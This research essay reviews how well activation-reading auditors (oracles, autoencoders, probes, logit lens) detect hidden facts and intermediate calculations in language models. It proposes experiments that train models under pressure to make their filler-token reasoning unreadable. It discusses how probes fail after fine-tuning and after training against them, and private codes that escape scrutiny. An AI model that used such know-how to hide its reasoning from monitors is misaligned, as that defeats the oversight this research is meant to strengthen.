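The simplest check is whether the auditor needs the activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on factual questions from earlier studies, such as which currency a country uses. A verbalizer trained on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64%, and so did the ordinary Llama model when given only the text of the question. Success on questions like these is therefore no evidence that a method reads anything beyond the input.

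A better test uses facts that only the model under study knows. Li and colleagues trained models on biographies of invented people with invented nationalities, foods and sports. The verbalizers had never seen these facts, and they got every question wrong. The researchers then swapped the roles, so the verbalizer knew the invented people and the model under study did not. A faithful verbalizer should have failed, but this one gave the "right" answer 12–45% of the time, depending on the category. Each category had at most ten possible answers, so some of this could be luck.

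Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test with their more broadly trained oracles. The test used invented people whose attributes were real foods, sports and so on, shuffled so that a name gave no clue. Accuracy on the open models rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with it, and reached 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. Although the oracles were wrong most of the time, they must have obtained some answers from the activations, because the prompt contained only a name.

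Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, compared an autoencoder's descriptions of activations with the original text. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify a writer's native language, a blogger's age group or the period of a book, using 32 different wordings of each question. For almost every wording, Qwen3-8B did better with the descriptions than with the text. This is good evidence that the descriptions added something Qwen3-8B could not report from the text, although the verbalizer, which writes the descriptions, may have drawn some of the conclusions itself.

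Autoencoders are worse at explaining why a model did something. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions could show that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, and neither longer training nor a better design improved the results much. They suggest activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. They also cite a 2026 study by Karvonen, Ong and others in which activation methods did no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether editing the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

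Individual claims need checking even when the general description is sound. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an autoencoder whose description of a text about Korean historical records included a false claim that the text mentioned a particular set of Korean royal annals. Claims were more often right when they concerned themes rather than details, and when they recurred at several positions rather than appearing at only one.

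Repeating the question to an oracle helps in the same way. In a secret-word test in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026), single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Among the 19.4% of cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3% were right. Asking the oracle how sure it is may not be an adequate substitute. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes earlier work in which a language model's written confidence barely predicted whether its answer was correct, and finds the same problem in some oracles.

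An oracle's probabilities can also contain information that its plain answers miss. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles based on Qwen tended to answer "No" whatever the question. On one test for sycophancy, their accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing. But when the researchers compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", the AUC was 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

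### Finding a behaviour is easier than following a calculation

These studies mostly test whether an auditor can detect a property or behaviour, not whether it can reconstruct a chain of intermediate steps. A habit of flattery shows up in thousands of conversations, and one good description can identify it. In the system of equations with the values 51, 102, 81, 243 and 164, each number matters for only one question, and the auditor needs all of them in the right order. But a number is easier to check than a motive, so an auditor that fails to find a secret loyalty might still be able to read a model's arithmetic.

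Methods that answer in words have done poorly in the few direct tests of whether they can read a calculation. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a 2026 post by Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, an oracle had to predict the answers to arithmetic problems that a model was about to solve without a CoT. It made up numbers regardless of the problem. It was also close to guessing at whether the model was about to answer A or B, with an AUC of 0.55. A bias towards one reply can't explain that result, because AUC doesn't depend on the threshold for choosing between them.

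Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen3-8B answer mathematics problems immediately and ran their autoencoders on the last position before the answer. A description passed if it mentioned a plausible way of solving the problem, such as Vieta's formula. Scores rose over the first 100 rounds of training, then declined over the next 400, even though the reconstructions kept improving. They suggest that describing details of the working may improve the reconstruction too little to be worthwhile. The test is lenient, since a description can pass by mentioning a method that would work even if the model didn't use it.

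The models in these tests were not concealing their reasoning, so the failures reflect the auditors' limits. In the filler experiments, by contrast, a plain logit lens recovered many intermediate numbers, so a more expressive auditor is evidently not better at every task.

One of Bazzani and Mossing's results is directly relevant to reasoning spread over many dots. To save time, they averaged activations over a window of several positions before describing them. This made a secret word harder to find, because the word was clearest at the start of the model's reply and averaging diluted it. But when Qwen3-8B had invented information, averaging helped until the window grew longer than the invented passage. An auditor who doesn't know how widely a model has spread its results should therefore try several window lengths.

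### Training a model to stay decodable

Developers could also train the model itself to keep chosen information readable. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (July 2026), Dingeto proposed this after finding problems with how natural language autoencoders are scored.

Dingeto changed one specific claim at a time in an autoencoder's descriptions and checked whether the reconstruction got worse. The reconstruction got worse for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The true share is probably higher, because the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Still, a description can evidently score well by conveying the gist while getting the details wrong.

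In small artificial experiments, the verbalizer and reconstructor also developed private codes, in which a false statement carried information the reconstructor could use. Swapping in a separately trained reconstructor exposed these codes because it could not decode them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such codes in their Claude autoencoders, whose descriptions still worked after being paraphrased or translated into French.

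Dingeto's proposed remedy, called RECAP, adds small linear classifiers, or heads, to the model during training. Each head has to read a chosen fact from a middle layer, and the model and heads learn together:

total loss = next-token loss + w · head loss

where w sets how much the heads matter. To keep the tungsten calculation readable, for example, a developer could add a head that must produce 74 from the vectors at the dots. The model would then have a direct incentive to store 74 in a simple form.

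The largest test used Pythia-160M, a small language model. The heads had to identify which words from a chosen set had appeared in the recent text. Dingeto then fitted new probes to check the result independently. Any decline in the model's predictions is measured by the increase in next-token loss.

| Words kept decodable | AUC of a new probe | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77–0.80 | – |
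| 64 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.010 |
| 512 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.14–0.20 |

An increase of 0.010 raises perplexity by about 1%, and Dingeto could not distinguish it from zero. For 512 words, perplexity rises by 15–22%, which would be a large loss of performance for a commercial model. The new probes were necessary because, in an earlier attempt with 512 words, the heads had achieved a low training loss by predicting that every word was absent, and a new probe could read nothing.

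The method also partly helped a new autoencoder. Of the words it claimed were in the text, 44% were really there, up from 6%. A probe separated its true claims from false ones with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 for the ordinary model. When Dingeto chose false claims to keep the reconstruction score high, the probe still reached 0.95, while the ordinary model's probe fell to 0.51. The experiment tested resistance to misleading explanations, not to a model trained to hide its activations.

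RECAP seems promising for tasks where the developer already knows the intermediate results, but it did nothing for words outside the chosen set. Its effect faded within a few hundred steps of further training unless the heads stayed in place. Recent words are also simpler than calculated values. Most importantly, a model could store 74 where the head expects it and calculate the answer another way. In Dingeto's experiments, changing the activations at the layer the heads read had almost no effect on the model's behaviour. So a developer would need a transplant or a similar test to tell whether the model used the readable copy.

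### Protecting an auditor from the training process

An auditor is more trustworthy if the developer has never used it in training, which should include using it to choose between models. If a developer trains 20 versions and releases the one that gets the cleanest result from an auditor, the choice favours any version that the auditor misreads as clean, even though the auditor's scores were never used to train the models. The developer could use one auditor during development and keep another for a final check. Similarly, Dingeto's separately trained reconstructor exposed codes that the original pair had developed together.

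Auditors' probes also need updating after the model changes. Dingeto found that probes fell almost to chance within 1,500 steps of continued training, although nothing in that training rewarded concealment. The information was still in the activations, since a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, with a constant shift, restored the probes' accuracy in all nine cases and needed no labels. Without this check, a developer could mistake an outdated probe's failure for evidence that the model had learned to hide something. Refitting may also help with deliberate concealment. Dingeto cites Wehner and Fritz (2025), who found that retrained probes could again detect a property after fine-tuning that took the original probe into account.

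A new decoder also needs to be tested on examples where the answer is known. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation contains from what an oracle can put into words. If an oracle doesn't mention tungsten, for example, an auditor should confirm that the oracle can recognise tungsten in an ordinary model before concluding that the activation doesn't contain it.

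Using several methods reduces the risk further, provided they don't all fail for the same reason. If three methods each miss a hidden fact 30% of the time and their misses are independent, all three miss it only 2.7% of the time. But real methods often share weaknesses. The logit lens and the Jacobian lens both use the output matrix, and activation oracles and natural language autoencoders usually start as copies of the model under study. A labelled probe and a KV-cache transplant would make a better pair, because the probe tests for a particular fact and the transplant works without any readable content.

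Using more methods also produces more false alarms. If three independent methods each wrongly flag 5% of harmless cases, at least one method will flag a harmless case about 14% of the time. An auditor could treat a single flag as a reason to investigate, and conclude that the model is hiding something only if a second method also flags the case or the model's answer changes after an intervention.

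## What would count as evidence either way?

Brauer and colleagues end their paper by asking whether "a more sophisticated auditor" could still decode a model trained to use extra tokens evasively, for example by spreading its computation across the residual stream. They also expect some cases to be hard: concepts whose words never appear, intermediate results (such as probability distributions) that no token stands for, filler that the model chooses strategically, and computation optimised to look like ordinary activity. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct test.

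A direct test would train a model to be hard to read, confirm that it still computes something at the filler positions, and then have auditors try to decode that computation. Several recent experiments do one part of this.

### The nearest experiments so far

In *The Temporal Residual*, Cai, Zhu and Arora (2026) fine-tuned two versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on reasoning traces in which filler tokens replaced 25–90% of the text. One version was standard, and the other had a second residual stream that carries each token's state to the next token, so that each filler token adds serial steps as well as width. The two did equally well when they had to answer immediately. With 1,024 filler tokens, the version with the second stream gained 10 points across six benchmarks, and its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 21% to 40%. The standard version lost about two points.

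The gain disappeared when the researchers set the carried state to zero at the filler positions. But they trained only one model of each kind with filler, included no training incentive to hide reasoning, and did not try to decode the reasoning. A decoder built for ordinary models might need changes, because the output matrix reads only the ordinary stream and the top third of the layers adds almost nothing to the carried one.

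If setting a state to zero lowers accuracy, the model needs something there, but it may have nothing to do with the question. *CALR* (2026) describes an example in a model that reasons through continuous vectors. Removing the vectors cut its accuracy from 43% to 1%, but accuracy was 42% with vectors from a different problem and 43% with a constant replacement. The model needed the vectors to be present, but they didn't have to contain anything about the problem. This is a less likely explanation for the model with the carried state, because that model gained nothing from the first 16 filler tokens and most of its improvement came between 64 and 1,024. Swapping the carried states of two questions would settle whether the model uses question-specific information in them.

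Baherwani and colleagues applied some training pressure, but to text instead of activations. They trained Qwen3-235B on pairs of word problems, with rewards meant to move its reasoning about the second problem into what it wrote about the first. Every time, the model learned easier ways to raise its reward. In one run, deleting the first piece of reasoning lowered accuracy on the second problem from 96.5% to 94.4%, and replacing it with a single random token restored the accuracy. So rewarding hidden reasoning doesn't guarantee that a model learns it.

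Ordinary reinforcement learning does not seem to have produced much hidden reasoning. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) replaced each of a model's reasoning traces with five traces of similar length from other questions. This made the original answer less likely on average in every model tested, and the paper concludes that the models were not reasoning invisibly. The result shows that the answers depended on what the traces said, but the models could still have done some hidden reasoning as well.

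### What a fair test needs

The easiest starting point is a model that already gains from filler, such as DeepSeek V3 or Kimi K2, on tasks whose intermediate values the experimenter knows. The experimenter would compare three groups:

- the original model
- versions trained further on the task for accuracy alone
- versions with the same further training plus a pressure towards unreadable activations at the filler positions

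The middle group is necessary because ordinary training can make an old probe useless, as Dingeto found. Without that group, the experimenter could mistake this drift for the effect of the pressure.

The trained groups should also match in their accuracy without filler and in how much filler improves it. If filler adds 30 points in one group and 10 in the other, the second group may be harder to decode only because its models do less computation at the filler tokens.

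In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small models the same few quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that the models showed each quirk about equally often, but the quirks were still much easier to read from activations with some training methods than with others. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained on it directly, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating another model's outputs. A test of hidden reasoning that used only one training method might therefore mostly measure the effects of that method. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every interpretability method on models trained in many different ways.

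The test of whether the filler matters must not depend on the lens. KV-cache transplants meet this requirement, but the experimenter must take the filler from different questions. If the filler matters, transplanting it from gold plus carbon should push the answer to tungsten plus carbon towards 85, while transplanting it from a reworded version of the tungsten question should change little. If both transplants have the same effect, the model is probably reacting to the disturbance. *Reasoning or Just Prompting?* (2026) applies the same logic to models that answer chemistry questions. If the latent states hold information about a particular molecule, replacing them with states from another molecule should lower accuracy or shift the answer towards that other molecule.

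*Reasoning or Just Prompting?* also notes that other pathways may carry useful computation. In a filler experiment, the position that produces the answer can still attend to the question and repeat the computation. An experimenter could block that attention in a second set of runs, so that information about the question can reach the answer only through the filler dots.

The experimenter should keep the auditors out of training and refit them afterward. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that a probe held fixed during training became unreliable, while a newly trained probe could read the same property about as well as in the original model. The paper tested harmfulness and dishonesty, which are broader properties than an atomic number, so the result may not carry over to intermediate values. But it is a good reason to report results for both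 the old and the refitted auditor.

When the auditor is a language model, refitting can teach it not to report what it is meant to find. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* describes oracles trained on the activations of models that constantly represented a hidden word, such as "leaf" or "moon". The oracles could learn not to report that specific word. The experimenter should therefore also test refitted oracles on ordinary models.

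### What each outcome would show

| Outcome for the model under pressure | What it would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| No gain from filler | The model has no useful filler computation to hide | Whether a better training method would have preserved it |
| A gain, but transplants between questions have no specific effect | The gain does not seem to come from question-specific content at the filler | Whether the model does the work at the position that produces the answer |
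| Transplants shift the answer, and the logit lens reads the values | This pressure did not hide the values from a cheap tool | Whether stronger pressure or another run would |
| Transplants shift the answer, and only a refitted decoder reads the values | The model changed how it stores the values but did not make them unreadable | Whether an auditor without labels could find them |
| Transplants shift the answer, and no decoder reads the values | The values are hidden from every auditor in the test | Whether a better auditor would succeed |

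The second outcome has a precedent in Qwen3-235B, which kept its gain on multiplication when the filler could not attend to the question. We would expect the fourth outcome if intermediate values behave like the properties in the probe experiment above.

The last outcome would be the most worrying, but only if the same auditors had succeeded on the group trained for accuracy alone. Otherwise their failure might be unrelated to concealment. The model might also have stopped calculating the expected values, for example by memorising the sums for common pairs of elements. Transplants between questions with the same answer but different intermediate values, such as tungsten plus carbon (74 + 6) and gold plus hydrogen (79 + 1), would help distinguish these cases.

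### Why a blank reading proves little

An auditor can fail to read a value that is clearly present in a model's activations, even when there is no reason to expect it to be hidden. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) showed this with digits copied from word problems. A standard probe, trained on many different problems, predicted one digit of the question from the activations at the end of the prompt. In Ouro-1.4B, a small looped model, the probe was right 15–23% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

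Merin then made ten copies of each problem that differed only in that digit, and subtracted the ten copies' average activation from the activation of each copy. This removed everything the copies had in common. The same kind of probe could then read the digit 92–97% of the time on kinds of problem it had not seen in training. So the original activations had contained the digit, as a small change among much larger ones. Training ordinary probes on more data closed only part of the gap. With about 45,000 questions, the best one reached 31% in a larger Ouro model and 52% in Qwen2.5-7B.

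A logit lens is in most ways a cruder tool than these probes, because it can't adapt to the model. An auditor who finds nothing with either should try sets of near-identical questions before concluding anything. These are easy to write for sums of atomic numbers, such as tungsten plus carbon, gold plus carbon and lead plus carbon. The auditor has to choose the questions, so the method would not help with a single suspicious transcript.

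### Why one successful decoding is not enough

Every token that Merin varied, including a colour word in an irrelevant sentence, left a trace in the activations at the end of the prompt. A probe that appears to read a value the model calculated may therefore be calculating it from the inputs.

A probe can also read a correct value at a position where the model doesn't use it. Merin asked Qwen2.5-7B for the capital of the country where a given city is located, so the model had to identify the country without writing it. At the last token of the prompt, a probe could read the country 92–100% of the time, but replacing the whole activation there with one from another question did not change the answer. The model used the country only at earlier positions, where swapping the directions that represented it changed the answer far more often than swapping random directions.

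Even a decoding that passes the causal check is evidence about only one trained model. Suppose an auditor successfully decodes ten models, each from a separate training run. If a quarter of all such runs produced a model that resisted decoding, ten successes would still happen about 6% of the time. The auditor could rule out a failure rate above roughly 26% with 95% confidence, but not a rate of 20%.

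### How many examples, and how many runs?

Suppose an auditor decodes 82% of examples from the models trained for accuracy alone, about the rate that Brauer and colleagues reported for DeepSeek V3 on sums of two facts, and 70% from the models under pressure. The usual formula for the number of examples needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Here it gives 7.84 · (0.1476 + 0.21) / 0.0144, or about 195.

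Only correct answers count towards the decoding rate, and DeepSeek V3 got 244 of 1,000 of these sums right with ten dots. At that accuracy, 195 usable examples require about 800 questions. The formula can also give the smallest difference that the test could reliably detect with a fixed number of questions (*Adding Error Bars to Evals*, 2024). For 244 correct answers per group, that is about 11 points.

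The examples have to be independent. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model evaluations, warns that treating repeated samples as independent makes the error look smaller than it is. Asking the same 195 questions with 10, 25 and 50 dots does not produce 585 independent examples.

A failure to find a difference must also be interpreted carefully. If an auditor decodes 82% of 195 examples in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −8 to +8 points, so the training pressure could still have made the models noticeably harder to read.

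The harder problem is that all the examples from one training run share the same weights. Medical trials that recruit whole hospitals have a similar problem. *Randomized community trial on nosocomial infection control educational module for nurses*, the protocol for a trial in Yemen, raises the number of nurses in each group from 93 to 163 because nurses at the same hospital are likely to resemble each other. An experiment with one training run per group is like a trial with one hospital per group, which can't separate the effect of the nurses' training from other differences between the two hospitals, however many nurses take part.

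If the true decoding rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of s, and each run supplies m examples, then

runs per group = 7.84 · 2 · (s² + v/m) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where v is the average of p(1 − p) in the two groups, or 0.179. More examples shrink v/m but do nothing to s².

| Standard deviation between runs | Runs per group with 195 examples each | Runs per group with unlimited examples |
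|---|---|---|
| 2.3 points | 2 | 1 |
| 4.4 points | 4 | 3 |
| 10 points | 12 | 11 |
| 27.7 points | 85 | 84 |

Three of these standard deviations come from *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which trained the same 35-billion-parameter model three times and changed only the random seed. The estimated standard deviation in accuracy was 4.4 points, larger than the effect of any change to the data or method that the paper tested. But with only three runs, this estimate is very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points, which means an experimenter using it to plan a study would need somewhere between two and 85 runs per group. The formula also slightly underestimates the number of runs needed when that number is small, and a t-test would raise the four in the second row to about five.

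Those figures describe accuracy, and decoding rates may vary less. Szablewski and colleagues trained one of their quirks with three orderings of the data and found that readability usually changed little. But that quirk was hard to read under most methods, which left less room for variation. Four or five runs per group therefore seem a reasonable minimum for a first test, with more if the results are inconsistent.

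### Would a small model be enough?

Repeated training runs are affordable only for small models. Brauer and colleagues needed three or four high-end graphics processors just to run compressed versions of DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, and the saved activations took up about a terabyte. Training a dozen versions of either model would cost far more. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers 50 complete pretraining runs of models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. Most runs of the same size developed in very similar ways, but a few were outliers, so an experiment with a single run could happen to use an outlier.

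If a small model trained from scratch learned to hide its intermediate values, that would show that training can make a transformer do this, but not how likely it is in a large pretrained model. A larger model has more room to hide these values. The model that Bharadwaj studied has 384 entries in each residual vector, according to *understanding hidden computations in chain of thought*, while DeepSeek V3 has 7,168. But a large pretrained model starts with internal representations already tied to words, and keeping these during training may be easier than replacing them.

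If small models failed to learn concealment, that would be weaker evidence about large ones. Filler is a precedent, since the commercial models of 2023 gained nothing from it and some later ones gained a lot. Small models may also be unusually easy to read. Copied digits in language models showed a large gap between being present and being readable, but a calculated value in the small transformers that Merin trained on uniform problems did not. Merin does not suspect concealment in either case, so the difference probably comes from the varied text around the digits.

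Whether a result carries over can depend on the model family as well as the model's size. The models in *The Model Organism Lottery* all had about a billion parameters, but the training methods that made quirks hardest to read sometimes differed between the two families. So it would be better to run the test in at least two families, many times at a small size and a few times at a medium one, and see whether decoding gets harder as models grow. One or two runs on a model like DeepSeek V3 could then test whether the trend holds.

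### What staying hidden might cost

Concealment may reduce accuracy. DeepSeek V3 solves 31% of the systems of equations without filler and 61% with it. If a version trained under pressure also scored 31% without filler but only 46% with it, concealment would have removed half of the gain. Comparing the two versions directly would then be unfair, because one does more useful work at the dots. The experimenter could instead compare the version trained under pressure with an earlier checkpoint from the group trained for accuracy alone, saved when it also scored 46% with filler.

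A model that stores each value in pieces might need more filler to match a readable model, for example 100 dots instead of 25, so the experimenter should measure the gain at several filler lengths.

If making a model's hidden reasoning harder to read greatly reduced its accuracy, that would be reassuring about accidental concealment. Training that rewards correct answers would then favour readable computation, and a model would be unlikely to move away from it without some other pressure. The finding would be less reassuring about deliberate concealment, because a developer who wanted an unreadable model might accept lower accuracy. The loss of accuracy could also shrink with longer training or larger models, so a single measurement would not show that it is permanent.

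If concealing its reasoning didn't make a model less accurate, training for accuracy would neither discourage concealment nor favour it, and the model might never develop it without some other pressure. The only related evidence concerns hiding from one known tool, which seems to have little effect on general performance. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, scores on general tests stayed roughly constant while the fixed probe stopped being a useful guide. Hiding from every tool that someone might fit afterwards is much harder, and nobody has measured how doing so would affect performance.

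The experimenter could also remove the pressure to conceal and continue training the concealing models for accuracy alone. If refitted auditors then found the values increasingly easy to decode, and the accuracy training group showed no such change, training probably produces readable computation by default. If the values stayed hidden, a developer could not count on later training to make them readable again.
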